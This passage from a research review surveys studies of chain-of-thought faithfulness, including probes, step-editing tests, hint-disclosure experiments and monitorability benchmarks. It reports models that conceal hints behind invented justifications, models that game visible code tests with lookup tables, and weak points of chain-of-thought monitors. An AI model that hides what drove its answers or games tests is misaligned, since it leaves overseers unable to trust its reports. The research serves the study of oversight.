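Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful chains and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%. Their classifier reached 85% with Qwen3 and 88% with Llama on BonaFide, and between 62% and 77% on the four parts of FaithCoT-Bench. Across all five sets, it averaged 75% with Qwen3 and 74% with Llama, compared with 66% and 64% for the best alternative methods. Small language models that judged only the text scored 58% and 50%.

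The activations clearly helped to predict the labels, but the labels limit what this result can show about faithfulness. BonaFide's labels are stronger than FaithCoT-Bench's, because a model that gives the same wrong answer as a hint very likely used the hint. However, they cover only whether the chain of thought mentions the hint, not whether it describes the rest of the computation. FaithCoT-Bench's labels depend on people reading explanations, and Jacovi and Goldberg argued that this method can measure only plausibility.

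The chains came from ten models in BonaFide and four in FaithCoT-Bench, but Wang and colleagues ran all of them through Qwen3 and Llama. They therefore measured the activations of these two models as they processed a finished chain, which may be very different from how the original model reached its answer. The classifier could also be picking up the wording of chains that admit to using a hint. On BonaFide, the words that best separated the two groups included "text", "provided" and "statement".

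## Do the written steps cause the answer?

Researchers can edit a chain of thought much more easily than a network's activations. If deleting or changing a step changes the model's answer, the model was using the text in some way. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the step, or it may have detected the change and compensated for it.

### Two routes from prompt to answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* puts the question as a causal diagram with two routes:

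```
prompt  →  chain of thought  →  answer
prompt  →  answer
```

On the route through the chain, the model works out its answer from the steps it has written. For the small program and the list [3, 5, 4, 9], it would get the output 1 from the written totals 3, 8, 7 and 16. On the direct route, it would get 1 from the program and the list, and the written totals would not affect its answer. A model can use both routes at once.

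The paper calls a chain sufficient if it determines the answer by itself. To measure this, the researchers show the chain without the prompt to a separate reference model and calculate the entropy of that model's answer:

H(A | C) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability the reference model assigns to answer a given chain C. If it assigns all its probability to the output 1, the entropy is 0. If it spreads its probability evenly over the program's five possible outputs, the entropy is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Low entropy alone doesn't show that the chain caused the answer.

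A chain is complete if the prompt adds no further information about the answer once the chain is known. It is necessary if changing it would change the answer, which is the same idea as a causally used step, applied to the whole chain. Trying every possible change would take far too long, so the researchers use gradients. A token's gradient shows how strongly the model's error on the answer would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent the token. They add up the sizes of these gradients and calculate the chain's share:

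necessity = chain total / (prompt total + chain total + answer total)

If the totals were 2 for the prompt, 7 for the chain and 1 for the answer, necessity would be the chain's share, 0.7. The prompt's share, 0.2, would measure the direct route.

To check these measures, the researchers compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its chains and that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 54.3%. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures. An alternative measure of necessity, based on hiding the chain and seeing how far the answer probabilities moved, wrongly ranked the DeepSeek model higher.

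This is weak support, because a useless measure would still rank two models correctly half the time. The gradient measure also adds up over tokens, so a long chain may score higher than a short one just because it has more tokens.

The researchers then tried to strengthen the route through the chain during reinforcement learning. They changed which parts of the text could contribute to each update of the model's weights, rather than rewarding models for good scores on the measures. In the version that worked most consistently, CoT Gradient, only the chain's tokens contributed directly.

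One task was arithmetic with a guess in the prompt that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, learned to follow the guess even when it was wrong. To test whether the guess affected the answer directly from the prompt or through the chain, the researchers changed it in one place or the other and compared the effects. The copy in the prompt came to matter more as ordinary training went on. With CoT Gradient, the copy in the chain mattered about as much as the one in the prompt, or more, and the model did substantially better on problems with wrong guesses.

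The results were more mixed on other tasks. When the researchers rewarded models for repairing code so that it passed a set of visible tests, the models learned to write lookup tables of the expected outputs. CoT Gradient didn't stop this, but it made the models much more likely to write the table in the chain too, where a reader could see it. On competition mathematics, it left accuracy unchanged and improved the faithfulness measures, but the model still followed false hints about as often as after ordinary training. (Whether a chain mentions such a hint is a separate question.)

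The study tested code repair, not code tracing. If its results carry over to tracing, CoT Gradient would make a model's output depend more on its written totals without making those totals more accurate.

### Four tests from 2023

Much of the later work builds on four tests that Lanham, Chen and colleagues published in 2023 in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The assistant's chains of thought were short, averaging four sentences.

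- **Early answering.** They cut the chain after each sentence and asked for the answer at once. If the answer was the same wherever they cut, the later sentences had not changed it.
- **Added mistakes.** Another model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error, and the assistant continued the chain from there.
- **Paraphrasing.** A model that couldn't see the question reworded the beginning of the chain, and the assistant continued. If the original wording had carried hidden information, accuracy should have fallen.
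- **Filler text.** They replaced the whole chain with rows of dots, much as Wei and colleagues had done, to see whether extra forward passes alone would help.

For early answering and added mistakes, the researchers plotted how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the cut or mistake. The score is the area above this curve, so 0 means the answer never changed. The table gives scores for five of the eight sets.

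| Questions | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (exams) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. LogiQA was unusual in that the chain often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, which suggests that a model can use its steps without benefiting much from them.

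The dots didn't raise accuracy on any of the eight sets, and paraphrasing made little difference. This model therefore seems to have benefited from the content of the steps.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. In a separate test on addition, the chain mattered less for larger models and for easier sums. This fits the theory of serial steps, in which a model needs written steps less if it can do the work in one forward pass. By the same reasoning, editing the trace of a loop should change a large model's output if the loop is long, but often not if it has only four items. The 2023 work did not test this on code.

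Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning, so they couldn't say how much weight each test deserved. Another problem with the test that adds mistakes is that the model keeps writing after the mistake and can correct it. The answer then stays the same even though the model took the altered step into account.

### When the last line states the answer

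Chains of thought often end with a sentence such as "The answer is 18." Lanham and colleagues avoided paraphrasing whole chains because a model could copy the answer from that sentence. Garcia (2026) argues in *The Last Word Often Wins* that the same sentence distorts tests in which researchers corrupt the steps.

Garcia gave models grade-school word problems from GSM8K together with worked solutions. In each solution, Garcia corrupted the beginning, middle or end by changing numbers and operations, then asked for the answer. One set of solutions kept the line stating the answer and another left it out. The results for Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, were:

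| Solutions | Intact | Beginning corrupted | Middle corrupted | End corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer line (100 problems) | 97% | 98% | 97% | 21% |
| Without the answer line (300 problems) | 96% | 94% | 90% | 92% |

Corrupting the end of the written steps causes a drop of 76 percentage points when the answer line is present, but only 4 when it is removed. The larger drop therefore doesn't by itself show that the important reasoning happens at the end. The rows come from different numbers of problems, but Garcia also reports a 76-point drop for the matched set of 300 with the answer line, so sample size doesn't explain the contrast.

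In another experiment, Garcia varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. Qwen 2.5-3B was right 95% of the time when the reasoning was corrupted but the answer line was correct, and only 40% of the time when the reasoning was correct but the answer line was wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it appeared at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when it appeared in a heading above the question.

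The effect nearly disappears in the largest model Garcia tested. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5-3B gave that answer on 63% of problems, Qwen 2.5-7B on all of them, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) on 30%, and Qwen 2.5-32B on 1%. When the answer line was removed, corrupting any third of the solution lowered Qwen 2.5-32B's score by at most 2 points. Garcia didn't test the leading commercial models.

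Removing the answer line can itself lower accuracy. With the reasoning intact, replacing the line with a neutral sentence reduced Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy from 61% to 27%. Garcia therefore also analyzed just the 76 problems that this model solved with either version. On those, corrupting the end lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and 11 without it, so the main finding held.

Garcia proposes three controls for future studies:

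- Test the model on the question alone, to make sure that it needs the chain at all.
- Record where the chain states the answer.
- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately.

If the chains have an answer line, researchers should also repeat the test without it and see whether the pattern changes.

Garcia presents part of this work as a replication of the method used by Lanham and colleagues, but Garcia's solutions were already complete. In the 2023 test, the model kept writing after the mistake and produced its own final line, so an early error could spread to the stated answer. The objection applies more directly to early answering, where cutting the last sentence may remove the stated answer.

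For code tracing, editing a finished trace is probably a poor test of whether a model used it. Suppose a trace of the small program ends with "the output is 1", and a tester changes the 7 in the middle to 10. A small model might still answer 1 by copying the last line. If the tester changes the last line to 4, the model might answer 4 without looking at the totals. A better test would be to delete everything after the changed value and let the model continue. These are inferences from arithmetic, as Garcia didn't test code.

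### Is the answer settled before the steps are written?

When reading a finished chain, a model might rely on the last line and still have needed the earlier steps to write it. To see when the answer becomes available, researchers have to follow the chain as the model writes it.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues used probes and early answering to predict the final answer to recall questions long before a monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, did from the text alone. The probe combined the activations from all the tokens so far, since probes that used a single token did little better than chance.

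The researchers quantified the contrast by measuring how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy improved as the chain went on, then averaging the difference between the two rates. A difference near 0 means that the text and the activations gained information about the answer at about the same rate.

| Model | MMLU (mostly recall) | GPQA (hard science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
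| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

These figures are differences in slope, so 0.417 doesn't mean that the probe was 41.7 percentage points more accurate. The MMLU figures are high because the probe's accuracy had little room to rise, while the monitor's caught up as the text revealed the answer.

In 215 of 522 MMLU chains from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from start to finish. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. Signs of reconsideration, such as backtracking, were less than half as common per step in these chains as in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such signs usually reflect real uncertainty, though they found no consistent link between when a model wrote one and when the probe's prediction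 changed.

One MMLU question was close to output prediction. It asked what `print tuple[0]` displays in Python 3 for a given tuple, which is a fixed sequence of values. The line is a syntax error in Python 3 because `print` needs parentheses. The probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. Later in the chain, the model identified the difference between the two versions and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. In this case the written steps contributed to the answer, but the question tests knowledge of Python's rules more than the ability to trace code.

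Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which the model settles on its answer. They cut each chain of thought off after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence. They call the sentence that produced the biggest rise in confidence the commitment boundary. In one open model, gpt-oss-20b, the biggest rise was typically 4.6 times the next biggest, so the model usually settled on its answer at a single sentence.

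On the same four sets of questions, the boundary fell 43% to 68% of the way through the chains of gpt-oss-20b, depending on the set, but only 13% to 23% of the way through those of Google's gemma-4-26B. Task difficulty therefore can't be the only thing that determines how much a model writes after settling on an answer.

Scalena and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, changing some of the numbers in its chains by up to 5 in either direction. The table shows how often the model kept its original answer.

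| Numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat biased against the later steps. When the researchers changed numbers after the boundary, the text before it stayed intact and was enough for the model to give the answer. When they changed earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text to use instead. Even so, changing half of the numbers in the later text altered more than a quarter of the answers. Some of those numbers probably restated the answer, which would fit Garcia's results.

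Garcia's own timing test seems to support the opposite conclusion. Qwen 2.5-3B wrote solutions to 200 GSM8K problems, and Garcia stopped it after each step and asked for the answer. It was right on 2% of the problems after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% after the full solution. Of the problems it eventually got right, it could answer only 3.5% after the first step. A 7-billion-parameter model could answer 4.1%.

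The three studies are compatible because they asked different questions about different tasks. Garcia counted an answer as early only if the model had it after one step, whereas a commitment boundary can come halfway through a chain. Scalena and colleagues also left out every chain where the model could answer correctly without any steps, so their results can't show how often that happens. The strongest evidence for early answers comes from DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, on questions that mostly need recall. A grade-school word problem needs several calculations in order, and a small model can't do them all in one pass. Boppana and colleagues found a similar effect of size on MMLU, where the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model started near chance.

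This suggests that a large model tracing code may settle on the output of a familiar sorting function before it writes the first state. On an unfamiliar program with a long loop, the answer should become available only near the end of the trace, because each state depends on the one before. If the model then checks its work, much of the checking may come after the commitment boundary. None of the three studies tested these predictions on programs.

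### Which steps matter?

A chain can be necessary even if many of its steps are not. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to score each step separately. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately afterwards, and measured how much its confidence in the original answer shifted.

A single test of this kind can miss a step that repeats or confirms another. If a chain works out 16 % 5 = 1 and then checks it, changing the check may have no effect on the answer because the model can still use the first calculation. In a forum post about an earlier version of the work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues call this an "or" relation, in which either step is enough to give the answer, as opposed to an "and" relation, in which the model needs both.

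They therefore ran the test twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

Suppose that with the earlier steps intact, the model gives its original answer a probability of 0.90 if the check is correct and 0.85 if it is not. With the earlier steps changed, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.10. The effects are 0.05 and 0.50, which average to a score of 0.275. A test that only used intact earlier steps would have measured an effect of just 0.05.

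Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has little effect on the answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less for their effect on the answer, as did about 35% of those from Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations. Models kept most of their accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but accuracy fell quickly when the highest-scoring steps were removed.

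They also trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 of its own shortened chains. Its accuracy on held-out MATH problems stayed at 88% while its average chain length fell from 732 tokens to 488, a reduction of one third, although the paper reports it as 66%.

"Decorative" is probably too strong a word for many of these steps. The model has to answer right after the step, so the score mostly reflects how much the step helps at that moment. In a trace with 1,000 iterations, the model may be unable to give the output after line 10 whether that line is right or wrong. Line 10 would then score close to 0 even if every later line depended on it. This may partly explain why later steps tended to score higher.

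The results from removing steps have the same limitation. Someone could delete 3, 8 and 7 from the small program's trace, leave 16, and still get the right output from the model, but that wouldn't show that the model could have written 16 without the other three numbers.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid this problem by letting the model finish. At every step, they generated 50 new continuations from the chain so far and counted how many reached the original answer. A step's importance, which they call its advantage, is the change in this proportion:

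advantage = chance of the original answer with the step − chance without it

"Without it" means the model writes a new step from the same point, which may be much like the old one. In a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark, a general one about the problem setup, left the chance unchanged. The second, about the coordinates of one point, led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

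Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of the steps from Qwen3-1.7B met this standard with the model's long reasoning mode off. The share was even lower with that mode on, though those chains contained many more steps.

They then tested whether language models could identify the consequential steps from the text. Without special training, even the best model scored far below the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Training helped, but mainly on chains that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained models rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in chains with wrong answers, compared with only 8% to 16% in chains with correct answers. The trained models would therefore be little help in finding the step that led to a correct solution.

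A step that is important to the reasoning can also have an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that always evaluates a logical expression correctly. Each intermediate result is needed, but the model would have written it anyway, so no step changes the chance of success. Similarly, if a model reliably traces the small program, writing 7 after 8 would have an advantage of zero, yet replacing the 7 with 10 could still change the output.

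For the same reason, a high chance of success at the start doesn't mean the model already has the answer. With long reasoning turned on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were likely to be correct from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before writing. But a model that traces a program correctly every time also has a high chance of success from the start, even if it can't give the output until it has written the last state.

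These measures also don't show whether a step the model uses means what it appears to mean. This problem becomes obvious when models learn from meaningless traces.

### What happens when someone alters the chain

Reasoning models can often recover from changes to their written steps that would have misled older models. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct chains from nine open models, using only problems that every model had solved. They altered each chain at five different points and had the model that wrote it continue eight times.

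There were seven kinds of alteration. A correct step written by another model and a paraphrase of the whole chain so far preserved the meaning. Random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia added noise. The other three were a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, and the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic.

Most models reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly all problems, however the chain was altered. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Changes near the start of a chain did more harm than later ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps interspersed with some of their own reasoning.

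Recovery depended more on the ability of the model that continued the chain than on which model had written the beginning. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of problems when it continued altered chains from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model recovered on 67% when it continued chains from QwQ-32B, about the same as with its own chains.

Models often wrote something like "Wait" just after an alteration. In unaltered chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, and this share rose sharply for a few sentences after noise or an error. To test whether such words help, von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" themselves on logic problems. Recovery improved by up to 20.5 percentage points when the alteration was an unrelated chain, but by less than 4 points for the other kinds of alteration.

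Paraphrasing did the most consistent damage, even though it kept the meaning. It removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of their later sentences. Three of the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote chains about 60% shorter than before. Lanham and colleagues found almost no effect from paraphrasing in 2023, but their model's chains were about four sentences long and contained little self-checking for paraphrasing to remove. So a drop in accuracy after paraphrasing doesn't necessarily mean the original wording contained a hidden code.

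After a wrong step, eight of the nine models also wrote 9% to 32% more than they had originally. The ninth, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote about five times as much after almost any interruption, even a correct step, so its extra length reflects something other than repairing errors. For the other eight, the extra text is evidence that the wrong step affected what they did next even when their answers stayed the same, an effect that comparing only the answers would miss.

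One of the logic problems was close to code tracing: the model must track seven objects as they change places. Von Recum and colleagues also tested whether models could find the first mistake in a written chain. On a similar task with shuffled objects, QwQ-32B found it 95% of the time and GPT-4 62%. But QwQ-32B found it only 53% of the time when the task was sorting words, so the ability to find mistakes varies a lot even among mechanical tasks.

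If someone replaced the 7 in a trace of the small program with 10, a reasoning model could probably go back to the code, correct the total to 7 and still answer 1. This is an inference, since the study didn't use programs. A tester would have to read the next few lines to find out whether the model had ignored the 10 or corrected it. If the model repeats the comparison of 4 with 8, it has detected the false total. If it continues from 10 and still outputs 1, its answer didn't come from the totals it wrote.

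## Does the chain mention what decided the answer?

A model that ignores its own written totals must get its answer from something else, such as a comment in the code or its memory of a similar program. Editing the chain can show that this happened, but not where the answer came from. Researchers can get around this limit by planting a source themselves.

### The hint test

In the hint test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, note the answer, and ask again with a hint that favours a different option. If the answer moves to the hinted option, the hint very probably caused the change, so they check whether the chain of thought mentions it. The result is a disclosure rate:

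disclosure rate = changed answers whose chain mentions the hint / all answers that changed to the hinted option

If a hint changes 40 of 100 answers, and the chains for 10 of those 40 mention the hint, the mention rate is 25%. The rate excludes the 60 unchanged answers.

The test goes back to a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Barez and colleagues describe it, one of the hints came from reordering the options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%. Their chains never mentioned the order and instead contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

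In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or made-up metadata that contained the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system and that the answer was A. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek. Chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to be brief.

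The Anthropic researchers thought models might disclose what decided their answers more often if they relied more on their chains, so they trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems. Claude did so more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of these settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. In one example, a model was asked which of four things increases the risk of cancer and given a hint that pointed to fish. It wrote a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

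### The same test can give very different rates

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version of the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. Among the runs with the five kinds of hint that added text to the prompt, the answer moved to the hinted option in 10,276, or about a third.

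The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the chain as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size did not reliably predict the rate. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% Anthropic had found. Young gives three likely reasons: the hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and the judges used different criteria. The choice of judge greatly affects the score even on identical chains. Young also classified the same chains with a keyword search and, if that found nothing, a vote among three other models.

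| What the hint told the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then a vote |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

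The gap for the professor hint is probably so wide because the keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the chain depended on the professor's opinion to reach its answer. If a model wrote that the professor favours C but then argued for C on other grounds, only the keyword search would count the chain.

Readers who see only the final answer learn much less about what decided it. In a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but the gap could also arise because final answers are often short and may just state the chosen option.

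Disclosure may also depend on whether the hint is helpful. Young cites Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones in a study of 445 logic puzzles.

The test also leaves out most of the data. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and that many then failed to mention the cue. It treats this omission as hidden unfaithfulness, which seems too harsh because a chain doesn't have to list everything that had no effect on the answer.

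### Opposite questions with the same answer

People rarely plant hints in their questions, so the test can't show how often undisclosed influences matter in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for such influences without planting hints. They asked 15 models pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", about properties such as film release dates, book lengths and place locations. In each of the 4,834 pairs, one answer should be yes and the other no.

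In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents, and again answered no. It answered no 198 times out of 200 to the first question and 126 times out of 200 to the second. Either argument could seem reasonable on its own, but the first implies that the answer to the second question is yes.

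The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and flagged a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, such as those about which book is shorter, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question with the lower accuracy was the one where this lean favoured the wrong answer.

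| Model | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short reasoning budget | 0.04% |

Arcuschin and colleagues think the models often leaned towards an answer because of how the question was worded, then built an argument for it. They acknowledge that reversing a question might instead make the model recall different facts. In about half of the flagged pairs for a typical model, the facts changed but the kind of argument did not. For example, a model might give one film two different release dates. In another 18%, the model used the same facts but argued differently, which a difference in recall can't explain. Probes could also partly detect this lean in the model's activations before it wrote anything.

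Ambiguous questions are a bigger problem for the lowest rates. In earlier versions of the study, the rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%, and better filtering lowered them to the current figures. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the remaining material is still ambiguous. Claude's 0.04% rate comes from only two pairs, so one or two ambiguous questions could account for all of it.

These rates don't show that models are far more faithful on ordinary questions than in the hint test. A high rate is good in the hint test, which measures disclosure, but bad here, where it measures the share of flagged pairs. The disclosure rate also counts only answers that a hint changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all question pairs, including the many where the model simply knew the facts. In Young's study, chains failed to acknowledge the hint in 30.3% of the runs where it changed the answer,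 but those were only 10.4% of all runs with these hints. The question-pair rate can't be converted to a share of the answers that the lean decided, because nobody knows how many there were. The question-pair method also misses any influence that leaves the two answers consistent.

### Does silence about a hint make a chain unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues argue from results like these that a chain of thought is not in itself an explanation of the model's answer. They still consider it useful for communication, but want researchers to check it against causal tests or the model's activations before relying on it. In one of their examples, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. If the chain reads "no obstacles ahead", engineers may look for the fault in the wrong place. In the July 2025 version of their paper, they counted 27 papers on autonomous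 systems that used chains of thought, and 17 of them treated the chain as a way to interpret the model.

Some evidence from activations supports their caution. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) reports that probes applied before a model had written any of its chain predicted whether it would use a hint just as well as a language model that read the whole chain did.

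Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. A network does many things at once, so any explanation in ordinary sentences must omit most of them. They first reproduced the usual result. Three small models failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. They then sampled many chains for each question and calculated how often at least one of k chains mentioned the hint. For one model given the professor hint, the rate was nearly 90% at k = 16. They take this as a sign that the model could report the hint but often left it out for lack of space.

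That result is weaker than it looks. If each chain mentions the hint with probability p, the chance that at least one of k chains does so is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 89% when p = 0.13 and k = 16. A model that leaves out the hint seven times out of eight would therefore produce much the same figure, and a user normally reads only one chain. Zaman and Srivastava point out that the rate hardly rose for other kinds of hint, but p may simply have been close to zero for those.

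Their second argument is better. They measured how much of a hint's effect passed through a chain that didn't mention it, using two comparisons:

direct effect = P(hinted answer | hint, old chain) − P(hinted answer | no hint, old chain)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, new chain) − P(hinted answer | no hint, old chain)

The old chain is the one the model wrote without the hint, and the new chain is the one it wrote with it. Suppose that the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the old chain and no hint. If adding the hint raises this to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If swapping in the new chain without the hint raises it to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The silent chains had helped to produce the answers, so they weren't just justifications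 for something the model had already settled. (Larger models gave more mixed results. With metadata hints, the new chains of Qwen3-32B made the hinted answer less likely.)

This shows that a chain can affect the answer even if it doesn't mention the hint. But that doesn't help a reader who wants to know why the model chose C. The chain gives an argument for C, and that argument did affect the answer, but the text doesn't mention the professor's opinion that lay behind it. Zaman and Srivastava call such a chain incomplete. Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of faithfulness, so the dispute is partly about what "faithfulness" means.

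The blogger nostalgebraist makes a broader objection in the post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. As Arcuschin and colleagues summarise it, other methods of explaining models have similar trouble with faithfulness and produce less expressive explanations.

### When the model needs to write

Hints like "the answer is A" are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything. The Anthropic researchers acknowledged that their tasks weren't hard enough to require a chain of thought, and that on harder ones a model might have to mention its real reasoning.

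Korbak and colleagues build on this by separating two reasons why a chain may be informative. A model may have to write because it can't do the task otherwise, or it may just tend to write down what it is doing. The tendency can be useful, since models that misbehave in tests often write things like "Let's hack", but a change in training could weaken it. The need to write has a firmer basis, because a model can take only a limited number of serial steps without text. *Monitorability Is Trainable* argues that whatever the model needs for its output is likely to be in the chain, but a fact that matters only to a reader may not be.

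Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that earlier work led by Emmons had found that on sufficiently difficult tasks the chain becomes a necessary part of the computation. They therefore chose hard benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, and kept only the responses with correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each chain from 0 to 4 on legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and on coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning a user would need to reach the same output. Scaled to 100%, the results for five reasoning models were:

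| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

Emmons and colleagues say that neither score measures faithfulness. A model could take the right answer from a hint, write a complete derivation leading to it, and score 4 on both.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the argument from necessity more directly in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025). Researchers gave three models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. A model that fails a problem once may solve it on a second try without a clue, so they used only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely.

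The 131 clues ranged from simple to complicated. One was a fake note from a programmer that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer was 4,056. For each clue, METR estimated how likely the model was to work out the answer if it had to reply at once. A clue counted as trivial if the estimate was 99% or more, and as requiring a chain if it was 1% or less. All three hints that METR copied from Anthropic's study were trivial for every model.

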